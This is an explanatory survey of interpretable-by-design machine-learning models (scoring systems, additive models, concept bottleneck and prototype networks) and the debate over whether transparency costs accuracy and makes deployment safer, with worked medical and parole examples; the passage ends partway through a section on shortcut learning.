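# Interpretable-by-design models in safety-critical use: transparency, accuracy and work with human experts

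## What interpretable-by-design models are and what is claimed for them

An interpretable-by-design model is a machine-learning model whose computation a person can follow from the inputs to the prediction. One example is a table of points that a doctor adds up to estimate a patient's risk of a disease. The opposite is a black box, a model that people can't follow because its computation is too complex or its owner keeps it secret. Deep neural networks, which pass their inputs through many layers of learned arithmetic, are black boxes because of their complexity. Hospitals, courts and lenders use both kinds of model, and researchers disagree about whether choosing an interpretable one means accepting worse predictions.

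A chart from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, presents accuracy and explainability as a trade-off. Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, showed it on 11 August 2016 to prospective bidders for a programme on explainable AI that the agency was about to fund. The chart plots prediction accuracy against explainability. Deep learning is high on accuracy and low on explainability, decision trees are at the opposite end, and other techniques are spread between them. Neither axis has a scale, and a label marks the explainability ranking as "notional". DARPA's written call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), described an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability. Gunning and Aha reprinted the chart in 2019 in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*. Turek, the programme's next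 manager, still showed it in 2021 in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, but also reported that a method first developed for explanation had raised an image classifier's accuracy on bird photographs from 82.3% to 85.0%.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues the opposite in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She calls the necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth and urges people who make high-stakes decisions to replace black boxes with interpretable models. She objects that the DARPA chart is not based on data and does not specify which algorithms it compares, and that comparing a 1984 decision-tree method with a 2018 deep network would be unfair. The chart also seems to assume one fixed dataset, whereas analysts normally clean and rebuild their data after looking at the first results. When Rudin worked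 on predicting electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed copy of the data. Because the team could read the models, it found faults in the data and false assumptions about its origin, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

The chart is therefore weak evidence for a trade-off, but one practitioner's experience is not strong evidence against it. Rudin calls the trade-off a myth, but the claim applies mainly to structured data with meaningful variables, such as age or number of past strokes. Rudin also accepts that some application might need a black box, but reports never having met such an application. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, print a chart much like DARPA's and add that it is meant for complex problems, since simple models compete well on simpler ones. People disagree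 about the trade-off partly because they have different problems in mind.

### Transparency by design and explanation afterwards

Rudin mainly criticises post-hoc explanation, in which a developer trains a black box and then applies a separate method to explain its predictions. LIME, a widely used method, fits a simple model to the black box's behaviour around a single case. SHAP divides a prediction into contributions from the input variables. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the result.

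Rudin argues against this practice without relying on experiments. If a simple explanatory model matched the black box on every possible input, it could replace the black box. If it matched on only 90% of inputs, a tenth of the explanations would be wrong, and a user could not tell which ones. The argument is strongest against explanations of a whole model. An explanation of a single prediction can be correct without being able to replace the model, although the user still needs some reason to believe it.

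An explanatory model can also match a black box's predictions without matching its reasoning. Rudin's example is a model that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again, using age and criminal history but not race. Because those variables correlate with race in the data, an explanatory model could reproduce most of the predictions with a rule about race, and so attribute to the black box a reason it never used. A faithful explanation states what actually determined the prediction. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) takes a milder line than Rudin on whether post-hoc methods can supply one. It grants that they can in principle, but finds no guarantee that they will, because ordinary training optimises for prediction and does not tie the prediction to variables that a person could read.

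*An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) notes that the two terms have no formal definitions and distinguishes them by stage, with one applying to building the model and the other to examining it once built. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) offers a sharper test. It counts interpretability as built in only if the model's readable parts are used to compute the output, so that changing them changes the output. A points table passes because changing the points for age changes the score, while a saliency map fails because altering it leaves the classifier's label unchanged. The survey still admits hybrids in which some information reaches the output through an unreadable side channel, and treats them as trading some transparency for performance.

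### How the main forms compute a prediction

For tabular data, where each column is a meaningful variable, the established forms are scoring systems, sparse decision trees and generalised additive models. All of them come from training on data, like a black box, but under a restriction on the form of the result. Rudin writes the basic version as a sum to minimise:

share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model

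Size may mean the number of rules, leaves or non-zero terms. The developer sets λ according to how much accuracy they would give up for a smaller model. At λ = 0.01, an extra condition is worth adding only if it reduces training error by at least one percentage point.

A scoring system is a short list of conditions with whole-number points. The user adds the points and compares the total with a threshold. If the user instead looks up the total in a table of probabilities, the system is called a risk score. Rudin reproduces a risk score for rearrest within three years of release. It has five conditions, each adding or subtracting one point, and the probability of rearrest rises from 11.9% at a total of −1 to 50% at 1 and 95.3% at 4. Each extra point multiplies the odds of rearrest by about 2.7.

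Doctors have written such scores by hand for decades, but finding the best one from data is difficult. Fitting an ordinary linear model and rounding its coefficients is easier, but Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) show in *Interpretable Machine Learning* how this can fail. If two coefficients are 5.3 and 6.1 and many others are near 0.3, rounding keeps the two large ones and sets the rest to zero, even when the small ones together carry much of the information. Algorithms such as RiskSLIM instead search over whole-number points directly. They take up to an hour for thousands of cases and tens of variables, and hospitals use one of the resulting scores in intensive care.

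A decision tree tests one condition at each branch and follows the results down to a leaf, which holds the prediction. A rule list is a one-sided tree in which the first matching rule determines the prediction. Rudin's example predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. US courts use COMPAS, a proprietary score with more than 130 inputs, for the same kind of prediction. COMPAS is a black box only because its owner keeps the formula secret, and Rudin judges from its documentation that the formula would be readable if published.

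Decision trees suit categorical data in which variables interact in complicated ways. A sparse tree has few leaves. Older training methods often miss the best sparse tree because they choose one split at a time and never revise a bad one. On a standard test problem, Rudin and colleagues compare a 16-leaf tree from an older method, which had 69.4% accuracy on new cases, with a 9-leaf tree from an algorithm that optimises the whole tree, which had 73.2%. A comparison that uses only the older method can therefore overstate the loss of accuracy from using an interpretable model.

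A generalised additive model replaces points with curves:

g(E[y]) = b₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, which for a yes-or-no question is the probability p of "yes". The link function g converts E[y] to a scale on which contributions add up, usually the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). The constant b₀ is the starting value. Each fⱼ is a curve for one variable, which a person can plot and read. Each optional fⱼₖ covers a pair of variables and is shown as a heat map. A scoring system is the special case in which every curve is a step function with whole-number values.

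The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a modern additive model that builds its curves from small decision trees. Training begins with a constant prediction. The algorithm computes the remaining errors, fits a very shallow tree to them using a single variable, adds a small fraction of that tree's output to the prediction, and moves on to the next variable. After many rounds, it sums all the trees that used a given variable, such as age, to produce that variable's curve. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (Fang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) points out that each plotted curve is a single best estimate, and that a fresh sample of data might give a different one. The usual check, refitting the model on many resamples, takes a lot of computing. Fang and colleagues average the trees instead of summing them, which lets them draw a confidence band around each curve with far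 less computing.

These forms have no direct equivalent for photographs or text, because a pixel means nothing on its own. Concept bottleneck models adapt the idea by first predicting properties that a person can name and check, then predicting the label from those properties alone.

### One patient, two models

Rudin and colleagues reprint a scoring system for sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing stops repeatedly during sleep. It adds 4 points for being 60 or older, 4 for high blood pressure, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30, and another 2 if the index is at least 40. It subtracts 6 for being female. A patient with more than 1 point screens positive and may go on to a clinic for testing. The table applies this score to an invented patient, alongside an additive model with invented numbers.

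| Input | Patient | Points | Additive model (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | 0 | −1.2 |
| Age | 64 | +4 | +0.6 |
| High blood pressure | yes | +4 | +0.5 |
| Body mass index | 33 | +2 | +0.4 |
| Sex | female | −6 | −0.7 |
| Age and body mass index together | 64 and 33 | none | +0.1 |
| Total | | 4 | −0.3 |
| Result | | screens positive | 43% probability |

The last step in the right-hand column converts log-odds to a probability: 1/(1 + e^0.3) is about 0.43. In both columns, the doctor can see what drove the result and work out what would change it. Without high blood pressure, the woman would have 0 points and screen negative. She would also have screened negative at 59 with the same other readings, because the score adds all four age points on the sixtieth birthday. The additive model's result changes more gradually with age. If its age curve stood at +0.5 for a 59-year-old,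 the probability would be 40%. The drawback is that clinicians can't memorise the curves as they can a points table.

Both columns describe the model, not the disease, so a person can follow the arithmetic perfectly and still misread it. For example, a contribution of +0.4 for body mass index does not mean that losing weight would lower this woman's risk by that amount. Mumuni and Mumuni add a related caution about linear models, which also applies to scores. When two inputs rise and fall together, as weight and blood pressure often do, their coefficients no longer show how much each one matters by itself.

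### The missing measure of interpretability

The description so far relies on the phrase "a person can follow", but researchers have not agreed on how to measure that. Rudin holds that no all-purpose definition of interpretability can exist, because what helps a judge differs from what helps a radiologist. Rudin and colleagues are untroubled by this, comparing it to the way researchers already choose among many measures of predictive performance. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) see a more serious problem. In *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, they argue that existing definitions don't tell a designer how to build an interpretable model, and that the research is ill-posed as a result. They propose their own definition.

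A model's size affects how interpretable it is as much as its form does. A decision tree with five conditions is easy to read, but one with 200 is close to a black box in practice. Rudin cites the psychological estimate that people can hold seven items in mind at once, give or take two. But Rudin and colleagues also cite earlier work finding that people distrust accounts that look too simple for the subject, so a smaller model is not always better.

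Whether a model is transparent also depends on who is reading it. A kidney specialist may understand an additive model based on laboratory values when the patient does not. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) observes that a technically complete explanation can still fail because it is too demanding for its reader, and proposes rating how well people understand the input variables before building a model.

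The lack of an objective measure of interpretability weakens both sides of the dispute about accuracy. *Improving Explanations* (2026) describes the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability as contentious, and reports the argument that researchers seldom observe it in practice partly because they have no such measure. But without one, they also cannot rule the trade-off out. They can measure the accuracy gap on a given task, which is the difference in predictive performance between the best black box and the best model of a stated interpretable form. The size of that gap depends on which forms and sizes of model the researcher allows.

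### Accuracy measures and safety-critical use

The simplest measure of predictive performance is the error rate, the share of cases a model gets wrong. When the outcome is rare, even a useless model can have a low error rate. If one patient in a hundred has a disease, a model that always predicts no disease has an error rate of 1%. Researchers therefore often report separately how many healthy people a model flags and how many sick people it misses.

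The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, measures how well a model's scores rank people. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For example, if two sick patients score 0.7 and 0.4 and three healthy ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the sick patient scores higher in five of the six sick–healthy pairs, for an AUC of 0.83. AUC depends heavily on who is in the sample. Rudin and colleagues describe a fertility-treatment model whose reported AUC was too high because the test set included many obvious cases.

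A model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the condition occurs. For example, among patients given a 43% risk, about 43 in every 100 should have the condition. A model can have a good AUC and still be poorly calibrated. Halving every probability from a well-calibrated model would leave the ranking of patients, and therefore the AUC, unchanged, but a doctor who relied on the halved probabilities would underestimate patients' risk.

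How much these errors matter depends on the use. A use is safety-critical when a wrong output can seriously injure or kill someone before anyone could realistically catch it. Rudin and colleagues think interpretability is probably unnecessary for advertising, and for outputs that a person can check and change afterwards, such as a computer-drawn outline of the heart's chambers. They think differently about self-driving cars, even very reliable ones, because if a fault in the vision system caused a crash, there would be no explanation for it. Parole and lending decisions are high-stakes but not safety-critical in this sense, though much of the evidence about interpretable models comes from them.

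### What advocates claim

Advocates make three claims. One is that transparency makes deployment safer, because people who can read a model can find its faults before it harms anyone and trace a failure after it happens. Rudin and colleagues do not promise that users will trust such a model. They count it as a benefit that reading the model may give users good reason to distrust it.

The claim that interpretability reduces accuracy little or not at all varies in strength. Rudin argues only that a loss is not inevitable, because many datasets admit a large number of almost equally accurate models, some of which are likely to be simple. Rudin and colleagues go further. They see no scientific evidence of a general trade-off and expect interpretability to improve accuracy over a whole project, because it helps analysts repair their data, though they concede that very small models almost always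 lose some accuracy. Barbiero (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, calls the trade-off an artefact of model design and reports interpretable language models that match equivalent opaque ones. Fang and colleagues, who also work on interpretable models, disagree. They write that such models can perform less well, and present the EBM as a compromise. Rudin also uses the claim to support a possible rule against deploying a black box in certain high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate interpretable model exists, although the rule would have little effect if such models turned out to be rare.

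The remaining claim is that interpretable models help experts. A doctor who can see that a score leaves out something important about a patient can allow for it, and one who can see a mistaken input can correct it. Rudin and colleagues repeat a slogan from the fertility literature, that interpretable AI enhances human decision-making while black-box AI replaces it. Testing the model alone cannot show whether interpretable AI does this. The relevant measure is team accuracy, the accuracy of the final decisions people make with a model's help. It can fall through overreliance, when people follow the model's advice even though it is wrong. DARPA planned from the start to test whether explanations improved users' performance on their tasks. It also listed correcting a system's mistakes among its goals, but warned that this was beyond most machine-learning techniques of 2016.

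## How concept bottleneck and prototype models reach a prediction

A concept bottleneck model makes a prediction in two stages. A concept encoder, g, usually a deep neural network, turns the input x into a short list of scores, one for each concept the developer has chosen. A label predictor, f, usually a much simpler model, then turns those scores into the label, so y = f(g(x)). The scores are the bottleneck because f receives nothing else, so the input can affect the label only by changing a score.

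*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its name, but researchers had built versions for recognising faces and animals by 2009. Networks that predict labels directly from pixels soon overtook those early versions in accuracy. Koh and colleagues convert such a network by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept, then penalising differences between those units' outputs and human-supplied concept labels during training. One of their models grades knee arthritis from X-rays using ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. Another identifies 200 bird species from 112 attributes, such as wing colour. People have to label concepts only in the training data, since the finished model predicts them.

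### A skin lesion, worked through

Take an invented model that estimates the probability that a skin lesion is a melanoma. It uses three concepts: an irregular pigment network (an uneven mesh of brown lines), a blue-white veil (a hazy bluish area) and symmetry. Its label predictor is a weighted sum on the log-odds scale:

logit = −2 + 3 × (irregular network) + 2 × (blue-white veil) − 1 × (symmetry)

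The encoder outputs scores of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1 for one photograph. A dermatologist examines the lesion, decides that the supposed veil is glare from the lamp, and sets the veil score to 0.

| Term | Score | Weight | Contribution | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Irregular network | 0.2 | 3 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Blue-white veil | 0.9 | 2 | +1.8 | 0 |
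| Symmetry | 0.1 | −1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Logit | | | 0.3 | −1.5 |
| Probability of melanoma | | | 0.57 | 0.18 |

The correction is an intervention. Only f runs again, not the encoder, so the other two scores do not change. The table also shows the dermatologist that the veil is the first concept to check, because it contributes three times as much as the irregular network.

*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case of the same kind. A skin-lesion model wrongly labelled a photograph as basal cell carcinoma, largely because of a high score for the concept "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting that score to zero produced the correct label.

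A person can do this arithmetic only if f is simple. In their X-ray model, Koh and colleagues used a small three-layer network for f instead of a weighted sum. A radiologist could still change a score and see how the grade changed, but could not work out the result from a list of weights.

### What an intervention changes

Like the contributions in the sleep apnoea table, the effect of an intervention describes the model, not the disease. In an example from Koh and colleagues, correcting the model's score for swelling in an arthritic knee could improve its prediction even if reducing the swelling itself would not change the arthritis.

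How a user enters a correction depends on what f takes as input. The melanoma model passes on probabilities, so a user can enter 0 or 1. Many models pass on raw scores, which have no fixed maximum or minimum. In their bird model, Koh and colleagues replaced a corrected raw score with its 95th percentile in the training data for "present" and its 5th percentile for "absent". They also corrected related attributes together, so that a bird whose wing had been marked red did not keep a high score for a black wing.

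Some networks predict concepts but do not support interventions. If a network has separate outputs for concepts and the label, editing a concept does not change the label, because the network does not compute the label from the concepts.

### Three ways to train the two stages

The training data consist of inputs, concept labels c and final labels y. In joint training, the developer fits both stages at once by minimising

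Σᵢ [ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ) ]

The index i runs over the training cases and j over the concepts. L_Y measures the error in the label, and L_C measures the error in one concept score. The developer chooses λ, which sets how much the concept errors count.

The skin lesion example shows why λ matters. Suppose the lesion was benign and had none of the three properties. If each error is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, the label error is 0.85 and the concept errors add up to 2.63, mostly from the veil. With λ = 1, the concept errors account for 75% of the total. With λ = 0.01, they account for 3%, so if an inaccurate veil score helps to predict labels, training is unlikely to correct it. With λ = 0, the concept errors don't count at all, and the model is an ordinary black box.

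When Koh and colleagues trained their X-ray model with λ = 0.01, replacing its predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased its error, because the scores no longer matched the concepts and f had adapted to those scores.

Sequential training prevents the label from shaping the encoder, because the developer trains g on the concept labels alone and freezes it before training f on g's scores. If g often misses veils, f can learn to rely less on the veil score. Independent training separates the stages by training f on the concept labels that people supplied. Its weakness is that f learns from zeros and ones but receives scores like 0.2 and 0.9 in use.

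Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025) write in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* that joint training often gives the best accuracy but lets concepts drift from their intended meanings, independent training keeps concepts closest to those meanings but tends to predict less well, and sequential training is a compromise. Koh and colleagues give a reason to prefer independent training where experts will correct the model. Their independently trained X-ray model was slightly worse than the others without corrections, but the best once all ten concepts had been corrected. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, also trained the stages independently for their experiments with users, and used only six concepts to limit mental effort.

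### When the concept list is incomplete

A bottleneck can block information needed to predict the label. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) tests this on celebrity photographs with 256 classes but only six labelled concepts. Six yes-or-no answers allow only 64 combinations, so a model that passed on nothing else could not tell all the classes apart.

The simplest remedy is to add a side channel, either unlabelled units in the bottleneck or a direct connection from the image to the label. In training, the model learns to use it for information the named concepts leave out. But the side channel weakens interventions. If it also carries evidence of a blue-white veil, setting the veil score to 0 removes only part of the veil's effect on the prediction.

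Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues instead give each concept more room. For concept i, their network computes two vectors (lists of numbers) from the image, one for the concept being present, cᵢ⁺, and one for its being absent, cᵢ⁻. It also computes a probability pᵢ that the concept is present, and passes on a mixture:

cᵢ = pᵢ cᵢ⁺ + (1 − pᵢ) cᵢ⁻

If the network gives a concept a probability pᵢ of 0.1 and an expert knows that the concept is present, the expert sets pᵢ to 1 and f receives cᵢ⁺ alone. During training, the method makes such corrections at random so that f learns to respond to them.

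Both vectors depend on the image, so two lesions with identical concept probabilities can receive different labels. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues regard the additional information in these vectors as a strength because training ties it to a particular concept, unlike the information in a side channel. But a user who reads only the probabilities no longer sees everything that determined the label.

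### Concepts without human labels

Labelling every training image for every concept takes a lot of work. A post-hoc bottleneck reduces that work by starting from a trained network. For each concept, the developer collects a few example images and finds the direction in the network's internal activations (the numbers its layers produce) that separates them from other images. Scores along these directions become the bottleneck. The new model computes its predictions from the scores, so it differs from a post-hoc explanation despite the name.

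Label-free bottlenecks also remove the need for examples. A language model lists visual properties that might distinguish the classes, and a model trained on captioned images estimates how well each property fits each image. The lists can include unsuitable properties. For skin lesions, De Santis and colleagues found suggestions such as "warm to the touch", which a photograph cannot show, and "medical report", which did not appear in the data.

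*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) identifies a structural fault in many of these models. The encoder multiplies the network's activations h by one matrix, W_c, to get concept scores, and the label predictor multiplies those scores by another, W_f. The result is W_f W_c h. Since the product of two matrices is a single matrix, the model is equivalent to a plain linear classifier on h, and the concepts may contribute nothing to the prediction. When Tapli and colleagues replaced the concept list with random strings, accuracy hardly changed.

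According to De Santis and colleagues, this is worst when there are enough concepts relative to the number of activations and f uses all of them, because f can then in effect reconstruct the activations from the scores. Making f use only a few concepts per label limits the problem. Tapli and colleagues instead propose adding a non-linear step inside the encoder, which prevents the two matrices from merging. This blocks one way of bypassing the concepts, but it does not make any individual score accurate.

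### Bottlenecks built from features the network has already learned

A list written in advance may contain concepts that a model can't learn from the data or that don't help with the task. De Santis and colleagues therefore take their concepts from a trained black-box network. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a small number of active units. Ideally, each unit responds to one recognisable property.

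GPT-4.1, a multimodal language model, then compares ten images that strongly activate a unit with ten that don't, and proposes a name for the difference. De Santis and colleagues treat the name as a hypothesis. They have GPT-4.1 mark whether the named concept is present in up to 1,000 images, train a new encoder on those marks to replace the autoencoder's units, and fit a sparse weighted sum of the new encoder's outputs. Naming and marking cost about 16 cents per concept, or roughly $12 for the 73 concepts in the skin-lesion model and $420 for the 2,648 in a model of everyday objects.

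They also limit how many concepts matter to a decision. In their strictest setting, five concepts on average account for at least 95% of the total contribution to a class. The names are still sometimes wrong. Some minor concepts for moles referred to skin tone, probably because the highlighting that marked the relevant area for GPT-4.1 had changed how the surrounding skin looked. In MIT's *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions* (2026), De Santis acknowledges that black-box models remain more accurate than these models.

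Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, also start from a sparse autoencoder but keep far fewer of its units. They train a black-box teacher model on the same task, then build the bottleneck one concept at a time. In each round, the method finds the cases where the bottleneck's output differs most from the teacher's, locates image regions that influence the teacher but not the bottleneck, and adds the unit that best accounts for the difference. In a model that classifies ten everyday objects, the eleventh round added a unit for toothed chains, which improved the recognition of chainsaws.

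The finished model adds concepts in the order they were discovered and can stop once its confidence is high enough. It passed 90% confidence on a photograph of a gorilla after two concepts, but needed 14 to reach 95% on one of a polar bear. The concepts are named last, when there may be only a few dozen left for a person to check.

De Santis and colleagues train each score to match its name, while Stammer and colleagues keep the original unit and look for words that describe it. Neither method corrects faulty reasoning in the black box. Stammer and colleagues point out that if the black box relies on a misleading shortcut, the bottleneck will reproduce it, although a short list of concepts should make the shortcut easier to notice.

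### Doubtful scores

A weighted sum produces a label even when the concept scores are uncertain. Rounding the scores to yes or no makes this worse by hiding the uncertainty. In the melanoma example, rounding gives concept scores of 0, 1 and 0, which produce a logit of 0 and a probability of 50%.

Zhang and colleagues replace the weighted sum with a template for each class that lists which concepts should be present. The model measures the distance between an image's scores and each template by adding up the differences. Suppose the melanoma template requires an irregular network and a veil but no symmetry, and the benign template requires the reverse. The lesion is then 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.0 from the melanoma template and 0.2 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.0 from the benign template.

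The model returns every label whose distance falls within a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.8 it would return no label and leave the case to the doctor, with 1.5 it would return melanoma alone, and with 2.2 it would return both labels. The developer sets the cut-off using cases held back from training, and can choose it so that the returned set contains the true label at least 90% of the time. That rate holds on average over many patients, and only if new patients resemble those in the held-back cases.

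### Prototype networks

Prototype networks compare parts of a new image with parts of stored training images, as a birdwatcher might compare a bird's head with a picture in a field guide. They need no list of concepts. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced the best-known version, ProtoPNet, and trained it to identify 200 bird species from photographs labelled only with the species.

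ProtoPNet first converts a photograph into a grid of seven by seven cells and describes each cell with a vector. A prototype is another vector of the same length. For each prototype, the network finds the cell at the smallest distance d and computes

similarity = log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε))

where ε is a small constant that keeps the score finite. A distant cell scores close to 0 and a near-identical one scores high. In one photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the prototype for that species' head scored 3.954 and the prototype for a Brewer's sparrow's head scored 1.447. The network multiplies the scores by learned weights, adds them up for each species, and converts the totals to probabilities.

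Training has three steps. The first moves cells from each species towards that species' prototypes and away from those of other species. The second replaces every prototype with the nearest cell vector from a training image of the same species, so each prototype corresponds to a real patch a user can view. The third adjusts the final weights.

The bird model has ten prototypes per species, which makes 2,000 prototypes to inspect. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) surveys later designs, which share prototypes between classes or remove redundant ones. ProtoTree arranges prototypes in a decision tree, and PIP-Net can withhold a prediction when no prototype matches well. Researchers have also applied PIP-Net to fractures in X-rays.

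### When "similar" means different things

ProtoPNet's explanations take the form "this part looks like that part", but the network measures similarity by the distance between vectors, which can be close even when the image patches look nothing alike. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* by adding noise too faint for people to notice. Afterwards, a prototype of a bird's head matched the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity score than the real head had received. The network still named the right species, so measuring its accuracy would not have revealed the faulty explanation.

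Hoffmann and colleagues also tested ordinary file compression, which is a more common problem than deliberate noise. They compressed the training photographs of half the bird species and trained new networks. A hospital could create a similar mix by pooling images from different sources. When they showed the networks uncompressed test photographs of those species, the similarity scores dropped sharply, although the pictures looked almost the same as the compressed versions. The networks had learned to use traces of compression, while the explanations displayed pairs of matching bird parts. Hoffmann and colleagues worry most about medical images, because users are less likely to recognise a bad match in them than in pictures of birds. Training against such disturbances helped but somewhat reduced accuracy.

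In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) asked people to rate the matches and found a gap between these ratings and the networks' scores. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that fine-grained ratings of vague qualities are unreliable, and that the study hid the networks' activation values from participants. These objections cast doubt on the size of the gap, but not on the compression experiment, which compared a network's own scores for two versions of the same picture.

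The similarity score does not distinguish whether two patches match in colour, shape or texture. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) addresses this by explaining the prototypes after training, which brings post-hoc explanation back into a model designed to avoid it. A prototype may also match several kinds of patches. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) presents a system in which users identify such prototypes and split them into separate concepts.

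The location of a match is uncertain too. ProtoPNet enlarges its seven-by-seven map of scores to the size of the photograph and displays it as a heat map. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) points out that this method assumes each cell still describes the corresponding part of the photograph after many layers of processing.

### What the architecture guarantees

In a plain concept bottleneck model, the label depends only on the concept scores. The model's structure guarantees this for every input, including inputs unlike any in the training data. The same is true of a prototype network and its similarity scores. Adding a side channel removes the guarantee, because information can then reach the label without passing through the concepts. With concept embeddings, the guarantee holds only for the full vectors, which people cannot interpret.

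The architecture does not guarantee that a score measures the concept it is named after. The encoder is itself a black box, and De Santis and colleagues concede that researchers have no systematic way to tell whether it has learned a concept as intended or something that merely accompanies it. Developers usually check the scores against concept labels on new images. This is useful evidence, but Koh and colleagues warn that an encoder relying on an accompanying feature will pass if that feature also accompanies the concept in the new images. This could happen with their own bird data, because they gave every bird of a species the same concept labels. For example, an encoder could score "black wings" correctly by recognising a crow from its beak.

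This uncertainty also affects interventions. When the dermatologist sets the veil to 0, f lowers the logit by 1.8, whatever the encoder was responding to. The resulting 18% is the better estimate if the score reflected only glare from the lamp. But if the score also reflected real signs of melanoma that the model has no concept for, the correction discards those too, and 18% is too low.

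## Arguments that transparency makes deployment safer, and the objections

Advocates give several reasons for expecting interpretable-by-design models to be safer in use. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, points out that people usually want interpretability because they expect it to serve another goal, such as safety, trust or public accountability. Each argument therefore needs premises about both the model and what people will do once they can read it.

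### Faithful explanations

An interpretable model's explanation is its own computation, so it can't be wrong about what determined the prediction. A doctor who knows the real reasons for a prediction can better judge whether to rely on it. If both premises are true, doctors should make fewer harmful decisions with an interpretable model than with a black box and a post-hoc explanation. Rudin illustrates the problem with post-hoc explanations using saliency maps for a photograph of a husky. The map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the one for "transverse flute". A user who saw only the first map might think the network was working properly.

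Zachary Lipton, a computer scientist, points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that people use "interpretable" for several properties. They may mean that a person can work through the whole computation, that each part makes sense separately, or only that the training algorithm is well understood. A linear model with thousands of heavily processed inputs has simple parts, but nobody could work through all of it. The argument that transparency makes deployment safer can therefore go wrong by using the word in one sense in the premise and another in the conclusion. In a concept bottleneck model, for example, a doctor can follow the label predictor, but nobody can follow the encoder.

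Advocates can answer Lipton by naming the property they mean, such as "a nurse can recompute this score by hand". That property can be checked, and it supports a claim about a specific benefit, though a much narrower claim than "interpretable models are safer".

A faithful explanation also describes only the model. If the training data were wrong, it can accurately explain a wrong prediction, and the doctor needs other knowledge to notice the error. Grammenos, Vrahatis and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI agents in Alzheimer's disease management* that clinicians need well-grounded reasons that fit accepted medical reasoning, but don't need to follow each computational step. They suggest that AI systems could write such justifications. Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanation applies here too, because a written justification can make medical sense without reflecting what the model computed.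 An explanation can be faithful to the model and also fit medical reasoning only if the model's inputs or concepts mean something to a doctor.

### Wrong inputs and the Rodríguez case

In 2016 a parole board in New York State refused to release Glenn Rodríguez, who had a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, the reason was a high score from COMPAS, a tool for predicting rearrest. Rodríguez found an error in one of the score's inputs. The company that owns COMPAS kept the weights secret, so he could not show how much the error had affected the score, and he went back to the board the next year with the same faulty score.

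The case illustrates the argument that publishing a model's inputs and weights should reduce the number of decisions based on wrong data. People make mistakes when they fill in forms, and someone who can see the inputs and their weights can spot a mistake and work out its effect. But Rodríguez found the error without knowing the formula, so his case supports only the part about working out its effect. The obstacle was also secrecy, not complexity, and the company could have removed it by publishing the weights. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) lists the difficulty of ensuring correct inputs among the problems with secret scores, along with possible violations of defendants' right to due process.

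Rudin also argues that models with more inputs are more exposed to typing errors. If each of the 130 or so inputs to COMPAS has an independent 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of forms (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) will contain at least one error, compared with about 5% for a score with five inputs.

A short score has fewer inputs to get wrong, but each error can change the result more. In the five-condition rearrest score described earlier, one wrongly ticked condition can raise a person's estimated risk from 26.9% to 50%, whereas one wrong answer among 130 may hardly change the result. A public formula also does not guarantee that anyone will check the inputs. In at least one American case, an error in a transparent score led to the release of someone who then committed a murder while on bail. A lawyer can check five inputs in a minute, which is an advantage, but experiments are needed to show how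 often people catch such errors.

A readable model can also show users that an input is missing. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, which judges are supposed to consider themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. They would see it at once in a published formula, although they could also learn it from a one-line warning on the score sheet.

### Finding shortcuts before release

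A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but may not do so once the model is deployed. Rudin cites a neural network for chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on some images. Hospitals often use portable machines for patients who are too ill to move, so the word can predict disease.
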